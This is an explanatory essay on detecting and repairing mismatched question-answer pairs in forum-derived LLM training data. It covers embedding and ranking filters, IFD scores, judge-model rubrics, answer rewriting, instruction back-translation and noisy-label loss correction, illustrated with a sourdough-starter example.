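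A filter can also compare an answer with the other replies in its thread. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 11,528 questions from the subreddit AskReddit to test measures that could do this. The researchers compared language models' answers with people's replies to the same questions, then repeated the comparison after randomly swapping the answers between questions. Embedding similarity clearly separated matched from swapped answers, by about two standard deviations. BLEU-1, which measures word overlap, fell only from about 22% to 17%, so unrelated answers still shared many words with the replies.

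Comparing replies works best in long threads where most people answer the question. If five of six replies to the sourdough question were recipes, the one piece of feeding advice would look like the outlier.

Models that process the question and answer together could in principle do better on tangential answers. They can use the question to identify the part of the answer about saving the starter, whereas an embedding model summarizes the answer without using the question. Most reward models work jointly, although in the *Poolwise* tests most of them penalized a related wrong prompt less than a random one. Developers who use reward scores as a filter also have to make sure the scores are comparable across questions. Joint models also need more computation, because they have to process every combination of question and answer they score.

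### Ranking an answer among a million others

*Consistency filtering* uses a rank instead of the fixed cutoff. It embeds every question and answer, compares each question with a large pool of passages, and keeps a pair only if the answer ranks near the top for its question.

Wang and colleagues filtered E5's training data by testing whether a model could match the two texts in each pair. They started with about 1.3 billion pairs, after dropping Reddit comments that scored below 1 or ran over 4,096 characters. They trained a model on all these pairs, then used it to rank each pair's second text among a million random passages by how well it matched the first. They kept the pair if that text ranked in the top two. About 270 million pairs remained, including 60 million from Reddit and 19 million from Stack Exchange.

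Most of the original 1.3 billion pairs came from Reddit and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering left 129 million pairs from these two sources, fewer than one in five. The removed pairs weren't necessarily mismatched, because the filter drops an answer even when only ten passages out of a million rank above it.

Counts from *Nomic Embed* suggest how many good pairs such a filter drops. Nussbaum and colleagues also kept only the top two, and had 98,304 pairs left from ELI5, the Reddit dataset of simple explanations. A widely used version has 325,475 pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5*. If they started from this version and removed nothing else, the filter kept between 30% and 35% of the pairs. This is a range because 98,304 is exactly six of their training batches, so they may have counted only full batches.

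Xu and colleagues checked ELI5 and found that only 10% of pairs lacked a valid answer. Even if the filter caught all of those, it must have dropped at least 55 of every 90 good pairs, or about 60%. The true mismatch rate may be higher, but even at 30%, the filter would have dropped half of the good pairs.

Questions from Yahoo Answers support the same conclusion. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Yahoo Answers* lists 659,896 pairs, each made of a question's title and its longer description. Nussbaum and colleagues had 196,608 such pairs left after filtering, about 30%. Few of these pairs can be real mismatches, because the same person wrote both texts for the same post.

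Losing good pairs matters less to developers who have more data than they need. With a million training pairs, filtering raised E5's average score on six search benchmarks from 34.9 to 40.7. With all the data, filtering raised the score from 50.0 to 51.6, even though the unfiltered set was several times larger. These benchmarks test search, where finding a passage on the right subject earns much of the credit, so the results don't show that a chatbot trained on the filtered pairs would better answer the question asked.

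Nussbaum and colleagues also compared selecting pairs by rank with selecting them by a fixed similarity cutoff. When they read some of the pairs the cutoff had discarded, they found good ones with low similarity, and models trained on the pairs it kept did worse at search than models trained on pairs selected by rank. Ranking can keep the answer to an oddly worded question, because that answer can still rank first even when nothing closely resembles the question. They also found that an embedding model with 22 million parameters regularly dropped good answers that shared few words with the question, so they switched to one with 109 million. *MOSAIC* (2025) describes the same ranking procedure, and *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) used it to select 1.6 billion pairs in many languages.

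Whether ranking catches the recipe depends on the other passages in the pool. If one passage in 100,000 is about sourdough starters, a random pool of a million contains only about ten, and the recipe may well outrank them all. A pool taken from a baking forum might contain thousands, including many pieces of advice on saving a starter, and the recipe would probably fall out of the top two. But the correct answer might also fall out, because other people's feeding advice fits the question just as closely. A developer who uses a more specialized pool therefore has to accept a lower rank, such as the top 20, or remove answers to duplicate questions from the pool.

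The E5 filter is also limited because its model was trained on the same noisy pairs it later scored. Wang and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to memorize noise only late in training, which should help with an isolated mismatch like the cast-iron advice. But if hundreds of questions about saving a starter are paired with recipes, the model will learn that pattern early and the filter will keep those pairs.

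### Whether the question makes the answer easier to predict

Language models offer another test. If an answer fits its question, a model should find the answer easier to predict after reading the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measure this with two averages over the *N* words of an answer:

s(A) = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | earlier words of A)

s(A | q) = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | q, earlier words of A)

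Both are the usual training loss per word, the first without the question and the second with it. The *instruction-following difficulty* score, or IFD, is their ratio:

IFD = s(A | q) / s(A)

Suppose the feeding advice has a loss of 2.5 per word without the question and 1.8 with it. Its IFD is 0.72, so the question removes 28% of the loss. The cast-iron advice has a loss of 2.0 alone and 2.08 after the sourdough question, so its IFD is 1.04 and the question made it harder to predict. Li and colleagues drop pairs with scores above 1, reasoning that the question and answer must be misaligned.

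IFD should work well for answers from the wrong thread, but it is much less suitable for mismatched answers that people wrote in response to the question. It tests only whether an answer is related to the question, and even a tangential answer is related. Someone wrote the sourdough joke in response to the question, so the question helps a model predict it. Including the question might lower the joke's loss from 3.0 to 2.8, an IFD of 0.93. The question about saving a starter also makes a recipe for a starter easier to predict.

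Averaging over words also pushes the IFD of long answers toward 1. Suppose the feeding advice has 40 words, so the drop of 0.7 per word reduces its total loss by 28. The recipe has 400 words, and its loss falls from 1.60 to 1.44 per word, which reduces its total loss by 64. Despite this larger reduction, the recipe's IFD is 0.90, because after the first paragraph the model can predict most of the recipe from the text so far. A developer who lowered the cutoff to 0.85 to remove the recipe would also remove many long answers that fit their questions.

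Li and colleagues also use the score in a way that works against fit. After removing pairs that score above 1, they keep the highest-scoring of the rest, because the model can still learn from these. They trained a model on only about 5% of Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, and people preferred it to the official Alpaca model on 49 of 100 prompts, with 25 ties. Models trained on the lowest-scoring pairs did worst. But on the sourdough thread, this rule would choose the joke first, then the recipe, and the feeding advice last. Alpaca contains few jokes, so the results are weak evidence of what the rule would do to forum data. *T-SHIRT* (2025) calls IFD a well-established measure of data quality, so developers may well try it on forum data.

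A developer might catch the recipe by checking whether an answer is easier to predict after the question it's paired with or after a similar one from the same forum. The recipe should be easier to predict after "How do I make a sourdough starter?", and the feeding advice should be easier to predict after the question it answers. Li and colleagues didn't try this. It would require a search for similar questions and at least one more pass through the model for every pair.

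### Judge models with a relevance rubric

The filters that need the most computation give the question and answer to a language model with written grading instructions. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) did this on a very large scale. They turned questions and requests from sources including Stack Exchange, Reddit and chatbot logs into about 18 million templates with blanks for the details. Software matched the templates with web documents, filled in the blanks, and took each answer mostly from the document's text.

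A judge model then graded each pair from 1 to 5. A 1 means the answer is irrelevant or off-topic, and a 5 means it addresses the request without unnecessary, vague or repetitive material. Patel and colleagues kept the pairs graded 4 or 5, which left more than a billion. To make this affordable, they used Flow Judge, which has only 3.8 billion parameters.

With a rubric, a judge can score fit directly, which none of the filters that use less compute do. A good judge should give the joke a 1 and the recipe perhaps a 2, even though the recipe is well written and on the right subject. It should pass "That smell is mould. Throw it out", since a rubric about relevance doesn't test whether an answer is true.

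The *FineInstructions* rubric combines fit with conciseness, so a forum reply that solves the problem after two paragraphs of unrelated personal story could get a 3 and be discarded. The judge also removed requests with badly filled blanks and answers that the document didn't support, so its rejection rate wouldn't measure mismatch alone. Because the answers came from web documents, the filter didn't have to handle forum jokes or replies to other commenters.

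Krishnappa and colleagues tested three judge models, with 14 billion to 34 billion parameters, on answers to 1,000 AskReddit questions. Each judge saw only the question and answer and gave two grades from 1 to 5, one of them for how directly the answer addressed the question. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was at least 0.85 among the judges. When the researchers swapped answers at random, the grades fell by an average of 2.0 to 3.5 times the standard deviation of the change.

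These results are encouraging for catching off-topic answers. The judges would probably agree less on forum data, because half of the pairs they graded were random swaps, which are easy to recognize. The experiment also didn't include good answers to similar questions. LLMBar's neighboring prompts are a closer test, and on those GPT-3.5 usually chose the polished answer to the wrong prompt. A weak judge may therefore give the recipe a 4, and the filter would then mainly catch jokes.

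Before filtering a large dataset, a developer can check a judge by pairing questions with well-rated answers to similar questions. Some of those answers will fit anyway, so a person needs to read the ones that the judge passes.

### Comparisons on labeled forum comments

The Qatar Living competition allows a direct comparison of detection methods on human-labeled forum comments. In 2016, twelve teams ranked the first ten comments in each thread by how well they answered the question. Nakov and colleagues scored the rankings by *mean average precision*. For each good comment, this measure takes the share of good comments among those ranked at or above it, then averages the results. If a thread's two good comments are ranked first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 83 out of 100.

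The best system scored 79.19, and the next four scored between 77.16 and 77.66. Most of the leading systems combined similarity scores with comparisons of sentence structure. Many also used clues that don't require reading the question, such as the word "thanks" or a comment's position in the thread. These clues are easy to compute and would catch many off-topic answers, but the sourdough recipe contains none of them.

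The teams did worse at ranking comments from the threads of *similar* questions by how well each comment answered the original question. The best score was 55.41. Part of the drop comes from the data, since only 9% of these test comments were good, compared with 41% in the first task. But the winning team also never tested whether a comment fit the original question. It scored each comment against its own thread's question, then divided that score by the thread's position in the search results. The second-placed team did compare comments with the original question and scored 52.95, although another version of its system reached 55.58. In 2016, checking the answer directly was therefore hardly better than checking whether the two questions were similar.

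Today's language models would probably do better, since these systems are ten years old. None of the studies above compares a vote cutoff, an embedding filter, IFD and a judge model on the same labeled forum answers. Their results can't be compared directly either, because they use different wrong answers, and almost any filter looks good when the wrong answers are random swaps.

### Good answers that filters remove

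Any filter that measures resemblance can reject a good answer because it is short. "Feed it" is a complete answer to the sourdough question, but it has little text to match. Indirect answers can also fail because they share few words with the question. If someone asks whether a shop is open on Sundays, "They close at noon on Saturday and open again on Monday" answers the question without repeating most of its words.

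It is harder to predict how the filter will treat replies that challenge the question. In one Stack Exchange pair that passed the E5 filter, a user asks whether killing Python will cause problems for Apache, a web server. The reply says the two aren't related unless the user's app runs on Python. It disputes the question's assumption but repeats its important words, so it looks similar. If a user asks for a cleaning product and the reply explains that their jar smells of nail varnish remover because the starter in it is hungry, that reply might be just as useful but shares fewer words with the question.

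Judge models can wrongly reject useful replies. They can recognize an indirect answer, but a strict instruction to check whether the reply "directly answers the question" could lead them to reject indirect answers and replies that dispute the question's assumptions. In Xu and colleagues' check of ELI5, replies that only disputed an assumption were as common as replies with no valid answer, so a judge that rejected both groups would drop about one useful reply for every mismatched one. The rubric should therefore explicitly count correcting a mistaken question as addressing it.

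Filtering also changes what a model learns from the remaining data. If a filter mostly drops short answers and keeps those that restate the question, a model fine-tuned on the rest will learn to write longer answers that restate the question. A developer can detect this by comparing average answer length before and after filtering, and by reading a few dozen rejected pairs.

### What remains after filtering

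Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 5% are mismatched. A filter catches 90% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly drops 10% of the pairs that fit.

| | Mismatched | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Dropped | 4,500 | 9,500 | 14,000 |
| Kept | 500 | 85,500 | 86,000 |

The mismatch rate falls from 5% to 0.6%, although about two thirds of the dropped pairs were fine. In general, if a share *m* of the pairs is mismatched, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly drops a share *f* of the rest, the mismatch rate afterwards is

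m(1 − c) / (m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f))

If the mismatch rate were 40%, closer to that of Qatar Living, 86% of the pairs the same filter dropped would be mismatched, but so would 6.9% of the pairs it kept. A filter that discards too many good pairs on one forum can therefore keep too many mismatched ones on another.

Accuracy is a misleading way to judge such filters. This one makes the right decision on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs, so it is 90% accurate, but a filter that kept everything would be 95% accurate. Nakov and colleagues ran into the same problem with data in which 91% of the comments borrowed from similar questions were not good answers. A system that rejected every comment was more accurate than nine of the ten competing systems.

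The 90% catch rate also doesn't distinguish between off-topic and tangential answers. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 mismatched pairs are tangential, and the filter catches 90% of the off-topic answers but only 30% of the tangential ones. It then drops 2,100 mismatched pairs and leaves 2,900, so the mismatch rate falls only to 3.3%, rather than the 0.6% a developer would expect after testing the filter with random swaps. Almost all of the remaining mismatches are tangential.

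Measuring the catch rate takes many labeled examples. An audit of 400 pairs with a 5% mismatch rate contains about 20 mismatched ones. If the filter catches 18 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Twenty examples are also too few to measure the catch rate for tangential answers separately.

For preference pairs, a developer should apply the filter mainly to the answer marked as better, because a mismatched answer marked as worse can be good training data.

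Developers can also combine a filter that takes little compute with one that takes more. In the example above, a judge could check only the 14,000 pairs (14% of the data) that the first filter flagged. If the judge also catches 90% of mismatched pairs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first filter's, it drops 4,050 mismatched pairs and 950 good ones. The final mismatch rate is 1.0% instead of 0.6%, but the dataset keeps 8,550 more good pairs. This only works for mismatches that the first filter flags. If similarity scores rank the recipe above the feeding advice, the judge won't check the recipe unless it checks every pair.

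## Repairing mismatched data instead of deleting it

Deleting the pair with the starter question and the sourdough recipe loses a sensible question and a good recipe. A developer can instead keep the question and have a model write a new answer, keep the answer and have a model write a question it answers, or keep both and reduce the pair's influence on training.

Sometimes the forum already contains a better repair. If a script attached advice about cast iron to the wrong question, the identifiers in the original data can be used to find the right one. The sourdough thread also has a correct answer with 4 votes, and using it takes less work than generating another.

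### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rewrote question-answer pairs from the web. They collected 18 million pages from education sites, forums and similar sources, and used a 72-billion-parameter model to extract any questions with answers. About 30% of the pages contained some, which gave roughly 5 million pairs. Many still contained unrelated text or answers without explanations, so two models cleaned them and added the missing steps. The final dataset had 10 million pairs, and training on it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 11.2% to 36.7%. That gain reflects the whole dataset, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone.

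People compared 50 rewritten pairs with the extracted versions and found that 78% had improved, but 10% now contained made-up material. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of fabrication could be from 4% to 21%. Today's models would probably make fewer of these errors.

Mismatched pairs carry an extra risk here, because the models had to fill in the reasoning that led to the *given* answer. A model given the question about the starter and the recipe might connect them by claiming that the starter is dead, and a relevance filter would then pass the false answer. A developer repairing mismatches should tell the model that the answer may belong to another question, and allow it to write a new answer from scratch.

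Questions can need repair too, especially if they were extracted without their context. For *MegaScience* (2025), a dataset of science questions, a model rewrote each question and answer with access to the source document. Some questions still referred to outside material afterward, and some answers still contradicted themselves or lacked information.

Other developers discard the human answer's text. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, took questions from two Stack Exchange mathematics sites and a competition forum, and had a 120-billion-parameter model write every solution. They used the forum's final answer only as a check, keeping it as the reference if at least one of 16 model solutions agreed with it and otherwise replacing it with the solutions' most common answer. They then deleted every solution that didn't reach the reference answer.

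This procedure should replace most mismatched forum answers, since they would rarely agree with any of the 16 solutions. It would also replace a correct human answer if the model always gets the problem wrong. The researchers read some of the replaced answers and found them mostly noisy or incomplete, so the trade-off seems reasonable for mathematics. The procedure requires questions with a short final answer that software can compare, and the researchers removed questions that asked for proofs. It also takes a lot of computation, with eight solutions per question in each of six settings.

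The results suggest that forum questions are worth keeping even if their answers are discarded. When Du and colleagues replaced half of the competition examples with examples from Stack Exchange, accuracy on a varied set of difficult mathematics questions rose in all six settings, and competition scores stayed level or rose slightly.

### What a model-written answer loses

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared original human text with rewritten and newly generated answers. The original texts came from web pages rather than forums, and a model wrote a question to match each one. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models on different versions of the answers, then used GPT-4 to compare these models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

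| Answers used for training | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text, filtered for fit | 51,200 | 87.4% |
| Rewritten web text, unfiltered | 51,200 | 90.5% |
| Rewritten web text, filtered for fit | 51,200 | 91.7% |
| Rewritten web text, filtered for fit | 25,600 | 90.2% |
| Written from scratch for the same questions | 25,600 | 87.6% |

The same model produced both the rewritten answers and those written from scratch, so the 2.6-point difference between the last two rows probably comes from information in the human text. GPT-4 may score chatbot-like prose higher, which would favor both kinds of model-written answers over the originals but wouldn't explain why the rewritten answers did better than those written from scratch. The rewritten answers were slightly less varied in wording than the web text, and those written from scratch were much less varied.

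This comparison favors rewriting when the human text fits its question. A mismatched answer is a worse starting point. The sourdough recipe contains little about rescuing a neglected starter, so a model asked to rewrite it would have to supply most of the advice itself.

Win rates also don't measure some of what forum answers offer. A reply such as "Mine did that too until I switched to rye" reports something a person observed. A model can write the same sentence without anyone having observed it. If three bakers disagree about whether to throw out half the starter before feeding it, a single generated answer may hide the disagreement. The bakers' mistakes are also partly independent, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake under thousands of questions. A second model trained on those answers would learn the mistake, with no dissenting replies in the data to correct it.

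Some developers keep some of the original answers for reasons like these. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data in which a model wrote new reasoning and final answers for most sources. For a set of safety questions, the developers kept the original answers and generated only the reasoning.

### Keeping the answer and writing its question

The second repair assumes that the answer is good and only the question is wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, developed the standard method, *instruction back-translation*, for web text that had no questions. They fine-tuned a language model on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the question from the answer, then used it to write questions for 502,000 passages. A second model, trained on the same pairs to predict the answer from the question, graded each new pair out of 5.

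Training on ungraded pairs didn't improve the model, however many the researchers added, but adding more top-graded pairs kept improving it. They used 41,821 of the 502,000 pairs, or about 8%. Back-translation can therefore create new mismatches, so a developer still has to filter its output. More than 8% might pass the filter if the source texts were well-written forum answers stored under the wrong questions, because web passages often aren't answers to anything.

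Filtering and rewriting can also work well together. Nguyen and colleagues got the best results from doing both, with 7-billion-parameter models as well as the larger ones in the table.

The main drawback of this method is that it loses the human question. Nguyen and colleagues compared questions from several sources by having one model answer them all and training on the results. Questions that people had typed to ChatGPT produced better models than back-translated ones, even after the researchers matched their lengths. Model-written questions can also be unnaturally complete. *HSS-Synth* (2026) prompts the model to list the text's essential points and state its target length, which produces a writing brief, whereas a person asking for a sourdough recipe wouldn't list its steps.

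Patel and colleagues avoid some of this by filling in templates made from real users' questions. At least 80% of each answer must come directly from the source document, so most of the human text survives. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal amounts of text. The model trained on their pairs scored 33.0% on a general benchmark, compared with 24.0% for training on the original documents and 27.1% for the best competing method of turning documents into questions and answers.

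A developer can check a new question by having a model answer it and comparing that answer with the original text. *BridgeAlign* (2026) includes this test, which would catch a question that is too vague. If the new question for the recipe were "Tell me about bread", the model's answer would look nothing like the recipe.

After writing a new question for a mismatched answer, developers can keep the original question as a negative example. *Suri* (2024) pairs each human-written text with a back-translated instruction and a corrupted version that the text partly violates, then trains the model to prefer the correct match. In a mismatched forum pair, the original question can serve as the corrupted version. For example, a starter recipe posted in reply to "Can I save my starter?" should score higher under "How do I make a starter?" than under the original question.

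A reward model trained only on that comparison could satisfy it by scoring every answer to the first question higher. Adding the reverse comparison, in which the feeding advice should score higher under the second question, prevents this because any part of the score that depends only on the question then cancels out. Forum threads lack the kind of example that these two comparisons provide together.

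### Preference pairs from users' posts

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, used back-translation to produce preference data without using votes. They took 60,000 texts from a large public collection that includes Stack Exchange, and processed them as follows:

1. A model reads a post and writes a question that a reader might have had.
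2. The same model checks whether the post contains enough information to answer the question. If not, the researchers drop it.
3. The chatbot they are training writes several answers to the question.
4. A reward model grades these answers, using the post as a reference.
5. The highest- and lowest-graded answers become a preference pair.

So the post's author helps decide which answer wins, but the chatbot never has to imitate the post. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the pairs with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

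| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% |
| Questions from UltraFeedback, graded without a reference | 26.6% |
| Questions from posts, graded against the post | 35.9% |
| The same, graded without the post | 31.1% |
| The same, without the check in step 2 | 28.9% |
| The same, graded against a random post | 16.7% |

The last row is the most informative for this subject because it shows that a mismatched reference was much worse than none. Grading answers against a randomly chosen post eliminated the entire gain from training, while grading without any post kept most of it. This is an extreme case because every reference was random, whereas a forum's tangential answers are at least on the right subject. A forum dataset with some mismatches would probably suffer a drop closer to the one from omitting step 2.

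In the researchers' data, a post's fit with its question seems to have mattered much more than its quality. With 25,600 posts, the win rate was between 30.6% and 32.2% whether the researchers used highly graded posts, poorly graded ones or both.

The trained chatbot did worse than the starting model on school mathematics and coding tasks, which the researchers attribute to a lack of suitable posts and a reward model with little training in reasoning. The method also treats one person's opinion as the standard. In the researchers' example, a user prefers cast-iron pans for steak, so an answer that recommends grilling is ranked lower. Other cooks might disagree, but the pair reflects only this user's preference.

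### Correcting the loss for unreliable labels

The third repair leaves the text alone and changes how training uses the label. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, worked with feedback on single answers, such as a like or a dislike. Some answers attract more wrong labels than others, so they estimate two error rates for each question and answer:

- μ is the probability that a helpful answer gets the label "unhelpful".
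- ν is the probability that an unhelpful answer gets the label "helpful".

Write ℓ₁ for the reward model's loss if the answer is helpful, and ℓ₀ for its loss if the answer is unhelpful. When the observed label is "helpful", the corrected loss is

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

and when it is "unhelpful", the corrected loss is

((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3 for recipes that resemble the one in the sourdough thread. A "helpful" label then gives a loss of 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀, and an "unhelpful" label gives 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁. Among recipes that are actually unhelpful, 30% get the first loss and 70% get the second, so their average loss is exactly ℓ₀. On average, training therefore proceeds as if every label were right. The formula requires μ + ν to be below 1, which means that helpful answers must be more likely than unhelpful ones to get the label "helpful".

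In the example, the correction makes a "helpful" label raise the score more than it otherwise would, so it doesn't work by giving each label less weight. "Unhelpful" labels for similar answers are needed to cancel the excess, which remains if readers like every tangential recipe.

Noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine μ and ν, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of reliable labels. A network predicts the two rates from the text, and the researchers use them to estimate the true labels. They adjust the network until these estimates match the reliable labels on similar questions and answers. They measure the match with optimal transport, which calculates the least total movement needed to bring one set of points onto the other.

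They tested the method on three datasets of rated answers, after converting the ratings to binary labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with each label's chance of being flipped depending on a separate reward model's predictions. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
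|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, although several other methods had a lower average absolute error. When the researchers used one error rate for all answers, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. This supports the idea that a developer needs to know which answers attract wrong labels, not just how many labels are wrong.

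In further tests, they varied the average error rate from 5% to 20%. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 at the highest rate, even with reliable labels for only about 1% of the training data. But a model generated all the errors from the text, which may make them easier to predict than real voters' errors.

### Applying the correction to vote pairs

Pan and colleagues present their method for single answers and leave preference pairs to future work. The algebra holds for any label with two values, so a developer could try replacing ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ with the Bradley-Terry loss for each possible winner. The calculation can be fragile, though, and nobody has reported trying this with CleanRM on forum votes.

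Take the earlier example of 100 pairs in which jokes beat correct answers 80 times. The correct answer should always win, so μ is 0.8. Suppose ν, the chance that a correct answer beats a joke that is actually better, is 0.05. The corrected loss multiplies ℓ₁ by 6.3 in the 20 pairs where the correct answer won, so these pairs have to outweigh the other 80. If the network underestimates μ as 0.7, the average loss becomes 0.6ℓ₁ + 0.4ℓ₀, and the reward model learns to give the correct answer only a 60% chance of being better.

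*Down-weighting* is simpler. The developer multiplies a suspicious pair's loss by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 amounts to deleting the pair. If all 100 pairs get the same low weight, the reward model still learns from them that jokes win 80% of the time, though other data now matters more. To lower that percentage, the developer needs a filter that can tell the wrong pairs from the right ones. If the 80 wrong pairs get a weight of 0.1 and the 20 right ones keep a weight of 1, the joke's share of the wins falls to 8 out of 28, or 29%.

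Down-weighting is most useful when a filter makes many mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 pairs, a filter flagged 14,000, of which 9,500 were good. Deleting all the flagged pairs left a mismatch rate of 0.6%. Keeping them at a weight of 0.2 would retain the equivalent of 1,900 good pairs, but it would also raise the mismatched share of the total weight to 1.6%.

### Choosing between repair and deletion

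None of these experiments compares all the repairs on the same mismatched forum pairs. The table applies them to the sourdough recipe.

| Choice | Resulting training data | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | The starter question with model-written advice | A full answer and a check | The advice is generic or wrong |
| New question | "How do I make a sourdough starter?" with the recipe | A short question and a check | The question is unnatural or a duplicate |
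| Lower weight | The starter question with the recipe, at reduced influence | A reliable score for each pair | The model still learns the mismatch |
| Deletion | None | A filter | The filter was wrong |

The best repair for the recipe is to write a new question for it, because the recipe is a good answer and its purpose is clear from the text. Generating a question also takes far less computation than generating a full set of instructions. The starter question can stay in the data with the feeding advice as its answer. If the data is for a reward model, the recipe can also stay as a second answer to the starter question, marked as worse.

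The joke isn't worth repairing. A model could write a question for it, such as "What's a funny thing to say about a smelly starter?", but few developers need thousands of question-answer pairs like that.

Deletion is also better when repair would add more faults than it removes. Suppose 5% of 100,000 pairs are mismatched and rewriting introduces errors into 10% of the pairs it changes. Rewriting every pair would fix at most 5,000 and damage about 10,000. Rewriting only the 14,000 pairs that the filter flagged could fix up to 4,500 and would damage about 1,400.

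Some questions also call for an answer that a model can't honestly give. If a user asks what it was like to run a village bakery in the 1980s and the only reply is about bread prices today, a generated answer would have to invent the memories. A developer who can't find a real answer should delete the pair.
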